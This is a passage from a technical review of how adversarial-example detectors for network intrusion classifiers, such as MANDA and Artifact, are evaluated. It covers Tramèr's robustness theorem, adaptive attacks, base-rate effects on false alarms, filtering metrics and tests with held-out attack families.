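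The new classifier first runs this system on the input. If the system gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts, and uses the label the system gives that one. If it finds none, it guesses a label.

Suppose an invented system judges flows by duration alone. A malicious flow lasts 10 seconds, and the system is robust on it for changes of up to 4 seconds:

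| Duration | System's answer |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 seconds | Benign |
| 6 to 9.5 seconds | Rejected |
| Between 9.5 and 10.5 seconds | Malicious |
| 10.5 to 14 seconds | Rejected |

An attacker shortens the flow to 8.2 seconds, a change of less than 2 seconds. The system rejects this flow, so the classifier searches between 6.2 and 10.2 seconds. The only accepted durations in this range are above 9.5 seconds and are labeled "malicious", so the classifier gives the right answer.

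This works for any change of up to 2 seconds. The original duration is always within the search range, so the classifier always has at least one accepted input to find. And no accepted input in the range can have the wrong label, because everything in the range is within 4 seconds of the original. The general proof gets this last step from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

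$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Here $x'$ is the accepted input that the classifier finds. The guarantee holds only up to half the original budget. If the attacker shortens the flow to 7 seconds, the classifier searches between 5 and 9 seconds, finds only durations labeled "benign", and misclassifies the flow.

Real systems are robust on only some inputs. The new classifier can fail only on inputs where the original system also fails, so its error rate is no higher. Tramèr compares this result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector that is robust at $\epsilon$, though that detector may reject more clean inputs.

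A robust classifier might be easy to build if it could take unlimited time, and then the theorem would not make detectors' claims any less believable. Tramèr concedes that this question is open, but points to evidence that a shortage of training data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. The new classifier needs no more data than the detector did, and uses its extra time only to search when an input arrives.

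### Using the theorem as a plausibility check

The theorem lets researchers compare a new detector with the best robust classifiers, which other researchers have tried much harder to break. If the detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either the detector is a major breakthrough or its tests were too weak. To make the comparison, Tramèr estimates the share of inputs on which the whole system is robust:

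$$\text{robust share} \ge 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - \text{classifier's error on clean inputs}$$

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. Tramèr applied this check to 14 image detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied the existence of a classifier much more robust than the best available. The table includes three detectors that researchers have also considered for network traffic.

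| Detector | Images | Robust share implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | At least 99% | 72% |
| Artifact | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | At least 67% | 54% |

The same arithmetic applies to MANDA on NSL-KDD. Against CW, with changes of up to 5% of each feature's range, MANDA caught 95.93% of adversarial flows at a 5% false-positive rate. The classifier's error on clean flows was 9.36%, so the robust share is at least 100 − 5 − 4.07 − 9.36, or about 82%. If CW were the strongest attack, this would imply that a classifier exists that labels about 82% of flows correctly under any permitted change of up to 2.5%. In Wang and colleagues' test, the ordinary classifier's accuracy under CW at that budget was 52.61%.

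The claimed improvement from 53% to 82% is large but could be correct, because training the classifier on adversarial flows might achieve the same. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained that way, so they provide no baseline for judging the claim. Studies that report only an AUC can't be checked this way, because the calculation needs error rates at a particular threshold.

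### When changes go only one way

The theorem applies only if the distance between inputs is a metric, which must obey the triangle inequality and be the same in both directions. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, a sticker-like region of altered pixels, violates the triangle inequality. Some changes to traffic violate the second condition, because an attacker may be able to delay packets or add padding but unable to speed up the network or shorten a message that the attack needs. Tramèr doesn't discuss one-way changes, so the argument below is inferred from his definitions and isn't a published result.

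The classifier's search no longer works when changes are one-way. Suppose it receives a flow that an attacker may have delayed. If it searches shorter durations, the range includes the original, but also durations that the attacker couldn't have reached from the original, which the system might mislabel. If it searches only longer durations, it can't find the original and may find nothing that the system accepts.

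A small example shows that the theorem itself fails here, and not just this proof. Imagine a network that produces only two clean flows, where attackers can add time or bytes but can't remove either:

| Flow | Duration | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean malicious | 2 seconds | 3,000 |
| Clean benign | 3 seconds | 2,000 |
| Altered version of either | 3 seconds | 3,000 |

Neither clean flow can turn into the other, because one would have to lose bytes and the other would have to lose time. A system that accepts only these two rows and rejects everything else is therefore robust however large the budget. But no classifier can be robust even to a change of one second or 1,000 bytes, because the same altered row could come from either flow and the right label depends on which. Detection can be much easier than classification when features can change in only one direction.

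The example requires attackers who disguise benign flows as malicious as well as the reverse. If attackers only disguise malicious flows as benign, as in Wang and colleagues' tests on CIC-IDS2017, the defender can treat every rejected flow as malicious, so detection and classification become almost the same task. The resulting two-class classifier is robust at the full budget, needs no search, and works whether or not changes go one way. However, any clean benign flow that the detector wrongly rejects becomes a false intrusion alarm.

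Anyone who claims that a detector stops evasion is therefore also claiming to have a fast, robust intrusion classifier, so researchers should compare the detector with such a classifier. In Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues' 2026 study, a classifier trained on adversarial flows usually did almost as well as the detectors. MANDA's published results on CIC-IDS2017 include no such comparison.

### MANDA's adaptive test

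The attacks in MANDA's main tests aren't designed to evade the detector, but Wang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on NSL-KDD. They reasoned that an attacker who knows about the boundary score would make flows far from the classifier's decision boundary. They modified CW to reach a chosen confidence, which is the classifier's probability for the wrong class minus its probability for the right one. They tested confidence levels of 10, 20, 40 and 80 percentage points. The table gives the AUCs for these tests and for ordinary CW.

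| Confidence gap | Boundary score | Manifold score | MANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CW | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| 10 points | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.952 |
| 20 points | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| 40 points | 0.903 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| 80 points | 0.895 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

The boundary score weakened as expected, while the manifold score improved slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that MANDA is effective against this type of adaptive attack. That conclusion is fair, but the attack targets only the weaker of MANDA's two scores.

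Raising the classifier's confidence makes an altered flow easier to detect with the manifold score, which measures how much the classifier disagrees with label spreading. Suppose label spreading gives the flow a 90% probability of being malicious. If the classifier gives it a 55% probability of being benign, 10 points more than malicious, the manifold score is 0.12. If the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being benign, 80 points more than malicious, the score rises to 0.40. MANDA as a whole did best against the most confident attack and worst against the least confident one, so an attacker who understood the whole detector would not choose high confidence.

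Wang and colleagues expect the manifold score to keep working because label spreading should still assign an altered flow to its original class. But label spreading is itself a classifier and can make mistakes, as it did under CW in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, although that attack targeted a different model. A full adaptive test would search for flows that fool the intrusion classifier while keeping both of MANDA's scores low, which this test doesn't do. The rules that keep a flow functional might leave few such flows, and that would be strong evidence for MANDA.

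The test also left out Artifact and CIC-IDS2017, the dataset on which the two published comparisons give conflicting results. It therefore can't show whether MANDA would still outperform Artifact against an attacker who knows the detector, or whether MANDA would remain effective on CIC-IDS2017.

### NetDiffuser, PASA and unaware attackers

NetDiffuser is a harder test for MANDA than FGSM, but it isn't an adaptive attack. Kumar and colleagues guide it using only the intrusion classifier's errors, then run MANDA and Artifact on the finished flows. The attack's imitation of real traffic happens to undermine Artifact's density score. MANDA does better than Artifact against NetDiffuser, but that doesn't guarantee it would do well against an attacker who also tried to lower MANDA's scores.

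Carlini and Wagner reason that a detector that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it will also fail against one who does. By that logic, Artifact's near-chance results on these flows make an adaptive test unnecessary. The main reservation is that the test may have included many flows that didn't fool the classifier.

Bhusal and colleagues make a stronger claim for PASA, describing it as robust even when the attacker knows everything about it. Their conclusion doesn't tie this claim to a particular dataset, and it leaves to future work attacks that limit the number of changed features or the straight-line distance from the original input. Traffic attackers may well prefer to change only a few features, since they can't control many of the others. Tramèr's plausibility check can't be applied to PASA's traffic results because the paper reports them only as AUCs.

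Most other traffic detectors have faced only unaware attackers:

| Detector | What the attacks used in its tests |
|---|---|
| TAD | No knowledge of the detector |
| Debicha and colleagues' 13 single-feature detectors | No knowledge of the detectors |
| RLD and FPC | No knowledge of the detectors |
| TIKI-TAKA's query detector | No attempt to avoid it |
| RePO | A full copy of the model, but a method designed for models without random masks |
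| Artifact, in both comparisons with MANDA | No knowledge of the detector |
| MANDA | No knowledge in the main tests, and only the boundary score in the adaptive test |

Bunzel and Siwakoti, who developed RLD and FPC, acknowledge that an attacker who optimised directly against the detectors could reduce their performance.

### Do real attackers know the detector?

Defenders can reply that a perfect-knowledge attacker is unrealistic. A company doesn't publish its detector's parameters, and an intrusion detection system that only sends alerts to administrators gives an attacker no direct feedback. On this view, a test with an unaware attacker better reflects what most networks face.

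Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, consider several levels of attacker access, including no access to the detector. Their image defence adds misleading features to the classifier's output to lure attacks into regions that a detector can recognise. They argue that assuming no access to the detector is reasonable when a separate check examines inputs before letting them through. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool attack succeeded 1.9% of the time when it ignored the detector and 3.3% when it used the detector's output. They also state that an attacker who could separate the combined model into its parts would defeat the defence.

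Keeping a detector's parameters secret may not help much if attackers know its design. In a limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. They trained a copy on separate data and altered images to fool the copy. Those images fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed without the defence. Against Artifact's density score on MNIST, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access.

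These results are for images, and a traffic detector could be harder to copy because each network has its own mix of ordinary traffic. In a benchmark, however, a random split of CIC-IDS2017 would give the attacker's copy almost the same training data as the defender's detector. A more realistic test would train the copy on traffic from a different network.

Tests with unaware attackers are still useful for rejecting weak detectors and for estimating protection against people who run published attacks unmodified. The results need a label stating the test conditions, which for TAD's highest scores are "familiar attacks, unaware attacker".

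## Metrics, false alarms and the cost of filtering

Even if no attacker knows about the detector, it has to work on traffic that is almost entirely clean. The AUC is a poor measure of this because it averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and operators can tolerate only the lowest ones. A detector that catches nothing until its threshold allows 1% false positives, and everything from then on, has an AUC of 0.99. But if one flow in 1,000 is adversarial, about ten of every eleven of its flags are false even at its best threshold.

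### From a balanced test set to real traffic

Wang and colleagues found that MANDA wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean flows in CIC-IDS2017 when its threshold was set to catch 95% of adversarial flows generated with FGSM. Their test set had equal numbers of clean and adversarial flows. With 1,000 of each, MANDA would correctly flag 950 adversarial flows and wrongly flag 67 clean ones, so 93% of its flags would be right.

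Now suppose a network carries a million flows, of which 1,000 are adversarial. MANDA still flags 950 of the adversarial flows, but it also flags 6.7% of the 999,000 clean ones, or about 67,000. Only 1.4% of its flags are correct, even though its threshold and error rates have not changed.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If a fraction $\pi$ of $N$ flows is adversarial, there are $N\pi \cdot \text{TPR}$ true flags and $N(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$ false ones. Dividing the true flags by the total removes $N$:

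$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The same relation is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

MANDA caught 95% of adversarial flows at a false-positive rate of 6.7%, so a flag from it multiplies the odds that a flow is adversarial by 0.95/0.067, or about 14. That is useful evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 999. In the same test, Artifact had a false-positive rate of 41.9% at the same detection rate, so its flag multiplies the odds by only 2.3. The table applies the formula to both detectors at these rates.

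| Detector and attack | FPR | Precision, half the flows adversarial | False flags per million flows, 1 in 1,000 adversarial | Precision, 1 in 1,000 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANDA, FGSM | 6.7% | 93% | 67,000 | 1.4% |
| MANDA, CW | 2.5% | 97% | 25,000 | 3.7% |
| Artifact, FGSM | 41.9% | 69% | 419,000 | 0.23% |
| Artifact, CW | 65.3% | 59% | 652,000 | 0.15% |

Artifact's AUC under FGSM was 0.92, only 0.04 lower than MANDA's, but Artifact would raise six times as many false flags. The proportion of one in 1,000 is assumed, and the true one could easily be lower. At one in 10,000, MANDA's precision under FGSM falls to 0.14%.

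Axelsson made this argument about ordinary intrusion alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are intrusive. Even if a system detects all 20, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine.

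Axelsson also considered how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. For half of MANDA's flags to be right in the example above, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, 70 times lower than the rate it achieved, while still catching 95% of adversarial flows.

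### Which clean flows to count

A test whose clean flows are all benign could give a high score to a detector that simply reacts to attacks, so the negatives should include undisguised attacks too. Their proportion also matters. If a fraction $m$ of the clean flows is malicious, then

$$\text{FPR} = (1-m)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{benign}} + m\,\text{FPR}_{\text{malicious}}$$

About a fifth of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are attacks, which is probably far more than on most networks. The table shows two hypothetical detectors whose overall rates are the same on such a mixture but very different when only 1% of clean flows are malicious.

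| Detector | FPR on benign flows | FPR on clean attacks | Overall, 20% attacks | Overall, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| B | 8% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 7.9% |

MANDA's published 6.7% is compatible with either pattern, because Wang and colleagues don't give separate rates for benign and malicious clean flows.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false flag on a benign flow wastes an analyst's time, or interrupts a legitimate connection if the system blocks what it flags. A false flag on a clean attack may do no harm if an analyst reviews the flow and recognises the attack. But if the system discards flagged rows, the intrusion classifier never receives an attack that it might have caught. A single false-positive rate combines these errors, so a benchmark should report separate rates for benign flows and clean attacks.

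### Flows that were already misclassified and attacks that failed

Wang and colleagues altered only correctly labelled flows, so mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway do not count as successful attacks. However, the detector's true-positive rate then does not cover malicious flows that evade the classifier without alteration.

Their NSL-KDD results show roughly how much this leaves out. Suppose an attacker tries to disguise 1,000 malicious flows with CW, and the classifier's overall accuracy of 90.64% applies to these flows. The classifier labels 94 of them benign even before they are changed. With changes limited to 5% of each feature's range, CW fools it on about 480 of the remaining 906. At a 5% false-positive rate, MANDA catches all but 20 of those. In total, 114 malicious flows get through, and the classifier would have missed more than four-fifths of them without CW.

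MANDA might flag some of those 94 flows, since label spreading may disagree with the classifier about them. Each flag would count as a false positive, even though it draws attention to a missed intrusion. The results could list these flows separately.

Leaving out misclassified flows may also make the test easier. Classifiers tend to misclassify flows that resemble another class, and label spreading probably mislabels many of them too. The altered flows in the test therefore come from originals whose class is relatively clear.

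Failed attacks raise a different problem. If a fraction $s$ of the altered flows fools the classifier, and the test counts all altered flows as positives, the detection rate becomes

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{all}} = s\,\text{TPR}_{\text{successful}} + (1-s)\,\text{TPR}_{\text{failed}}$$

When each feature could change by at most 1% of its range, FGSM fooled the NSL-KDD classifier only about 7% of the time. If every attempt counted as a positive, failed attacks would make up about 93% of the positives. A detector that caught 95% of the failed attacks but only 20% of the successful ones would then have a detection rate of 90%. One that caught 95% of the successful attacks and 20% of the failed ones would have a detection rate of 25%, although it would be much better at stopping evasion.

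An operator may still want to know about failed attempts, because they show that someone is probing the system. That is a reason to report them separately from successful attacks.

### Accuracy after filtering

A detector's error rates don't show directly how well the classifier and detector work together. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues placed MANDA in front of the classifier, removed every flow it flagged, and calculated the classifier's accuracy on the rest:

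$$\text{acc}_{\text{filtered}} = \frac{\text{correctly labelled flows that pass the filter}}{\text{all flows that pass the filter}}$$

They then defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall from the classifier's accuracy before the attack:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{before}} - \text{acc}_{\text{filtered}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

Wang and colleagues had used the same formula with the accuracy measured under attack without a filter. The table shows some of the results on CIC-IDS2017 as percentages.

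| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy before attack | Under attack | After filtering | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | PGD | 95.30 | 5.59 | 70.14 | 26.40 |
| One hidden layer | PGD with diffusion | 95.30 | 71.98 | 69.85 | 26.71 |
| Five hidden layers | PGD with diffusion | 96.51 | 59.38 | 74.81 | 22.48 |
| Two-layer convolutional | PGD | 95.53 | 4.47 | 75.55 | 20.91 |
| Two-layer convolutional | PGD with diffusion | 95.53 | 78.19 | 60.43 | 36.74 |

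Across four classifiers, filtering raised accuracy in all 12 tests with standard attacks. With the diffusion versions of those attacks, it raised accuracy in five tests and lowered it in seven, including all six with convolutional networks.

Kumar and colleagues interpret the declines as a sign that MANDA fails to identify the altered flows. But a filter that couldn't tell good flows from bad would remove both at the same rate and leave accuracy roughly unchanged. To lower accuracy, it has to remove correctly labelled flows at a higher rate than mislabelled ones. If $a$ is the accuracy before filtering, $a'$ the accuracy after it, and $k_c$ and $k_w$ the shares of correctly and wrongly labelled flows that pass, then

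$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{k_c}{k_w}$$

For the fall from 78.19% to 60.43%, $k_c/k_w$ is 0.43, so a flow that the classifier had mislabelled was more than twice as likely to pass the filter as one it had labelled correctly. This may be because many diffusion-generated flows fool both the classifier and label spreading. The filter passes these flows because the two models agree on the wrong label, but it rejects flows that fool only label spreading.

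This calculation assumes that both accuracies refer to the same set of flows, which may not be true. Under PGD, accuracy rose from 5.59% to 70.14%. If the test set contained only altered flows, MANDA must have removed at least 97.5% of those that fooled the classifier while passing nearly all of those that didn't. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 is unlikely to do that. The filtered set probably included clean flows too, which would raise its accuracy whatever the filter did. The paper doesn't report the proportion of clean flows or the number of flows that MANDA rejected.

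The attack success rate can also count damage done by the filter as the attacker's success. The NetDiffuser paper's claim of a success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher matches a test on CICDDoS2019 using a classifier with five hidden layers. The diffusion version of FGSM lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 99.82% to 97.39%, a success rate of 2.4% by the unfiltered formula. Filtering with MANDA then lowered accuracy to 64.37%, which raised the success rate to 35.51%. Ordinary FGSM had a success rate of 5.58% after filtering. Most of the apparent advantage therefore arose at the filtering stage. Running MANDA on traffic with no altered flows would show how much the filter alone lowers accuracy, but the results tables don't include this control.

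Accuracy after filtering also does not reflect how much traffic the filter removes. Suppose a classifier labels 900 flows correctly and 100 wrongly. One filter removes 90 of the wrong ones and nothing else, which leaves 900 correct flows out of 910. Another removes 99 of the wrong ones and 810 of the correct ones, which leaves 90 correct flows out of 91. Accuracy is 98.9% in both cases, but the second filter has rejected 91% of the traffic. Papers should always report the share of flows rejected alongside the accuracy on the remaining flows.

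### What happens to rejected flows

Wang and colleagues describe MANDA as rejecting adversarial flows before they reach the classifier. In a passive intrusion detection system, which only reads a copy of the traffic, discarding a row doesn't stop the corresponding packets. Unless the flag raises an alert, the attack goes ahead unreported, so a detector that silently drops flows can help an attacker evade the classifier.

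A system that blocks flagged traffic avoids this problem but makes false flags more harmful. At MANDA's 6.7% false-flag rate, it would block about one clean connection in 15. Kumar and colleagues point out that blocking benign traffic can itself be a serious denial of service, and an attacker could try to cause it by making ordinary traffic look suspicious.

Sending flagged flows to an analyst is safer but takes a lot of work. The version of CIC-IDS2017 used to test MANDA has about 2.4 million flows from five days. At a 6.7% false-positive rate, a detector would raise about 32,000 false flags a day. At one minute per flag, checking them would take 67 people working eight hours a day, for a test network with 12 victim machines.

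*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same dilemma for ordinary intrusion alarms. Acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. The odds formula shows why waiting for more evidence could help an adversarial detector. Suppose all flows from a given source are either clean or adversarial, with the same odds of 1 to 999, and MANDA's errors on them are independent. One flag gives a 1.4% probability that the source is adversarial, two flags in a row give 17%, and three give 74%. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. A device that sends nearly the same unusual but harmless flow every minute may get a false flag every time.

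The remaining option is to pass flagged flows to a second model, as DLL-IDS does with its label-spreading classifier. Every flow then gets a label, which allows a fair comparison with the original classifier on the same traffic. If the detector flags a fraction $r$ of the flows, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{system}} = (1-r)\,\text{acc}_{\text{passed}} + r\,\text{acc}_{\text{flagged}}$$

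where the last term is the second model's accuracy on flagged flows. False flags cost little if the second model labels those flows correctly. Its accuracy on a general test set may be too optimistic a guide, because the clean flows that a detector flags are probably harder to classify than average.

Kumar and colleagues tested filtering only with MANDA, partly because they thought Artifact offered no way to deal with adversarial flows after detecting them. But any detector's flags can be used to remove flows or pass them to a second model, so they could have run the same test on both detectors.

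### Reporting at a low false-positive rate

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. More than half of the papers used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable, such as measures that hide the effect of rare attacks.

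Their experiments include two cases in which AUCs differed little but detection rates at a low false-positive rate differed a lot. One compares a neural network for finding security bugs in source code with a much smaller linear model. The other compares Kitsune, the intrusion-detection system that TAD's parallel classifier was modelled on, with a simple rule that flags unusual numbers of packets in a ten-second window.

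| Task | Model | AUC | TPR | At an FPR of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Neural network | 0.984 | 81.8% | 2.9% |
| Finding bugs | Linear model | 0.986 | 96.3% | 2.9% |
| Detecting a botnet infection | Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Detecting a botnet infection | Packet-count rule | 0.998 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

Arp and colleagues recommend computing the AUC only up to a false-positive rate that is manageable in practice, and discussing how much work the false positives would cause. They also recommend precision and recall for rare events, but warn that these can mislead when a test set contains too many positives. MANDA's 93% precision on a balanced set could mislead in this way. A benchmark for adversarial detectors should therefore compute precision for several realistic proportions of adversarial flows instead of taking it from the test set.

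They also warn against choosing thresholds on test data. For this reason, the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is a more useful measure than the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of adversarial flows requires labelled examples of them, which a network's owner won't have for a new attack, but setting the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate requires only clean flows. Researchers should also report the false-positive rate that this threshold produces on new clean flows.

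Measuring such a low rate takes a large test set. With 1,000 clean flows, a rate of 0.1% produces one false positive on average, and the observed count could easily be zero or three. With 100,000 clean flows, the expected count is 100 and the 95% margin of error is about a fifth of the rate, provided the flows are independent. The near-copies in CIC-IDS2017 are not independent, so the real margin is wider.

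The results should also cover several random seeds, because a threshold at the extreme end of the clean scores can move a lot between runs. Each run should use a new data split and retrain both the classifier and the detector, since a new classifier leads to different adversarial flows. Suppose a detector catches 40%, 48%, 55%, 62% and 70% of adversarial flows in five runs at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The average is 55%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so a single result of 60% from another detector would not show that it is better. Testing both detectors on the same five splits and reporting the difference for each split would make the comparison much clearer.

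## Held-out attack families, other traffic and other tables

A threshold set on clean traffic keeps its false-positive rate only while new clean traffic resembles the old. New attack types, applications and devices all break this condition. Zaro compared how intrusion classifiers perform on attack types missing from their training data with how they perform on altered versions of known attacks.

### Leaving out one attack family at a time

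Zaro originally planned to use altered and mixed attack flows as a substitute for "zero-day" attacks, which nobody has seen before. The study included real held-out attack families only to check that the substitute behaved like them. It didn't, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper.

For the held-out test, Zaro removed one of six attack families, retrained each classifier on benign traffic and the other five, and measured the share of the missing family's flows that the classifier caught. The threshold allowed alarms on 1% of benign flows. For the robustness test, Zaro trained the classifiers on all six families and tested them on altered attack flows at the same false-positive rate. The robustness score is the lowest detection rate under any of the attacks with a budget of at most 0.2, which is enough to roughly double a typical feature's value. The table gives the percentage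 of attack flows caught, averaged over five random seeds.

| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered known attacks, worst case | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Held out: DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Held out: DDoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Held out: port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Held out: FTP and SSH password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
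| Held out: botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Held out: web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average of held-out families | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

The robustness score is 24 to 72 percentage points higher than the average for held-out families. DoS and DDoS dominate the score because it pools all flows, but the gap is still 23 to 66 points when every family has equal weight. The score is also a poor guide to choosing a classifier. The two tree-based classifiers have the same robustness score, yet XGBoost catches only about half as many flows from held-out families as the random forest.

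Zaro used an exact solver to search every permitted combination of changes to a sample of flows. At a budget of 0.2, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the flows could not be changed to evade the random forest, and 100.0% could not be changed to evade XGBoost. Weak attacks therefore don't explain the trees' high scores.

All four classifiers caught the unfamiliar DDoS flows, probably because DoS flows in the training data look similar. The neural networks, however, missed about 96% of DoS flows after training on DDoS. Results also varied widely between random seeds. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two of the seeds and less than 26% with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The botnet and web attack results come from only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions about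 those two families.

XGBoost's AUC for held-out port scans was 0.949, meaning that a random port scan scored higher than a random benign flow about 95% of the time. But it caught only about 10% of the scans, because the threshold was set at the 99th percentile of benign scores.

Zaro repeated the experiment twice. For the first repeat, the training data came from earlier in each family's capture than the test data. The second used the improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and three seeds. Neither included the FT-Transformer. Each cell gives the worst-case result for altered attacks, then the average for held-out families.

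| Classifier | CIC-IDS2017, split by time | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.5 / 69.6 | 99.8 / 83.3 |
| XGBoost | 98.2 / 37.2 | 99.1 / 71.0 |
| 1D-CNN | 80.3 / 18.2 | 96.3 / 28.5 |

The gap appears in both repeats, but its size and causes vary. XGBoost caught 4% of unfamiliar password guessing on CIC-IDS2017 and 100% on the 2018 data, so a result for one attack family may not hold on another network. The same institute staged both datasets, so they are also related.

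### False alarms on new kinds of clean traffic

Zaro tested intrusion classifiers, not adversarial-example detectors. Detectors carry the opposite risk of false alarms, because many of them flag inputs that look unlike their training data, and these can include unaltered attacks from a new family.

One of Zaro's baselines, an isolation forest trained only on benign flows, suggests how large this problem could be. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it flagged 61.0% of port scans, 0.3% of DoS flows and no DDoS flows. Each of those flags would be a false positive for an adversarial detector using the same score. The detector's overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.6% if such scans made up 1% of clean traffic, and to 7% if they made up 10%.

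Attackers can alter flows to make them look less unusual. When the SimBA attack targeted the isolation forest directly with a budget of 0.5, the detection rate fell to 0.5%. A detector that relied on the forest's anomaly score could therefore flag unaltered attacks more often than altered ones.

Researchers could test for this by adapting Zaro's method. They would remove one attack family from all the data used to train the classifier and the detector, including the clean reference data, and then measure how many unaltered flows from that family the detector flags. They could do the same with a benign application. Neither published comparison of MANDA and Artifact reports such a test. Holding out an adversarial attack such as CW, the test missing from TAD's results, is different because the classifier and detector would still have seen the underlying network attacks.

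Measuring the true-positive rate on a held-out family is harder because, under the strict definition, only a flow that the classifier originally labelled correctly can become adversarial. XGBoost caught about 10% of the 2,309 unfamiliar port scans in each test set, which leaves roughly 220 to alter.

### A common test for tree-based classifiers

Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, compared four tree-based classifiers. They used both the original and corrected versions of the Tuesday and Wednesday traffic from CIC-IDS2017, along with HIKARI, a 2021 dataset that includes encrypted traffic. Every classifier received the same 24 features, mostly timing measurements, and the same training and test split. The researchers attacked the classifiers with A2PM, Vitorino's method for keeping changes typical of a class,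 and allowed at most 15 rounds of changes.

They trained each classifier twice, once normally and once after adding a slightly altered copy of every malicious flow to the training data. After normal training, the attack reduced the share of malicious flows caught to below 0.2% in 11 of the 12 cases. The table shows the percentage caught under attack after training with the altered copies. LightGBM is another boosting method, and EBM (explainable boosting machine) is a tree-based model designed to be easy to interpret.

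| Classifier | Original CIC-IDS2017 | Corrected version | HIKARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74.1 | 99.1 | 69.5 |
| XGBoost | 76.5 | 99.6 | 44.7 |
| LightGBM | 73.1 | 86.1 | 15.6 |
| EBM | 60.1 | 95.0 | 46.1 |

Under the common conditions, the benefit of this training clearly depends on the dataset. On the original CIC-IDS2017, it lowered the random forest's detection rate for unaltered attacks from 88.6% to 74.3%, although Vitorino and colleagues conclude that it did not harm performance on ordinary traffic. After normal training, XGBoost detected 0.17% of the altered attacks on HIKARI and EBM detected 14.86%. Vitorino and colleagues write that both detected more than half, which confuses precision with recall.

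The normally trained random forest caught 0.01% of altered attacks on the corrected data, whereas Zaro's caught 99.7%. Part of this difference is probably due to the size of the permitted changes, since A2PM set no small fixed limit on them. The choice of features may account for more. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely heavily on features the attacks could not change, such as measurements of the server's replies.

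*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea. It reports that seven columns of CIC-IDS2017 can each separate benign from malicious flows with more than 97% accuracy using a single threshold. Four of the seven describe the server's packets, which Zaro's attacks did not change. The table that Vitorino and colleagues used contains none of the seven. A robustness result is therefore weak evidence about a type of classifier unless it comes with a list of the features the classifier could use and the features the attack could change.

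Adversarial-example detectors for traffic have had no such common test. The MANDA, TAD and PASA papers each used a different classifier, table and set of attack restrictions. Part of the reason is probably that publishing a file of altered flows isn't enough. Flows altered to fool one classifier may not fool another, detectors that read hidden layers need the classifier itself, and a fixed file can't represent an attacker who adapts to each new detector.

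The tree benchmark solves the first problem by running the same attack procedure separately against each classifier. A detector benchmark could include a few trained classifiers, the flows altered to attack each one, clean flows from familiar and held-out families, and a rule for setting thresholds. Attacks that adapt to the detector would still need a separate test.

### Detectors for tree ensembles

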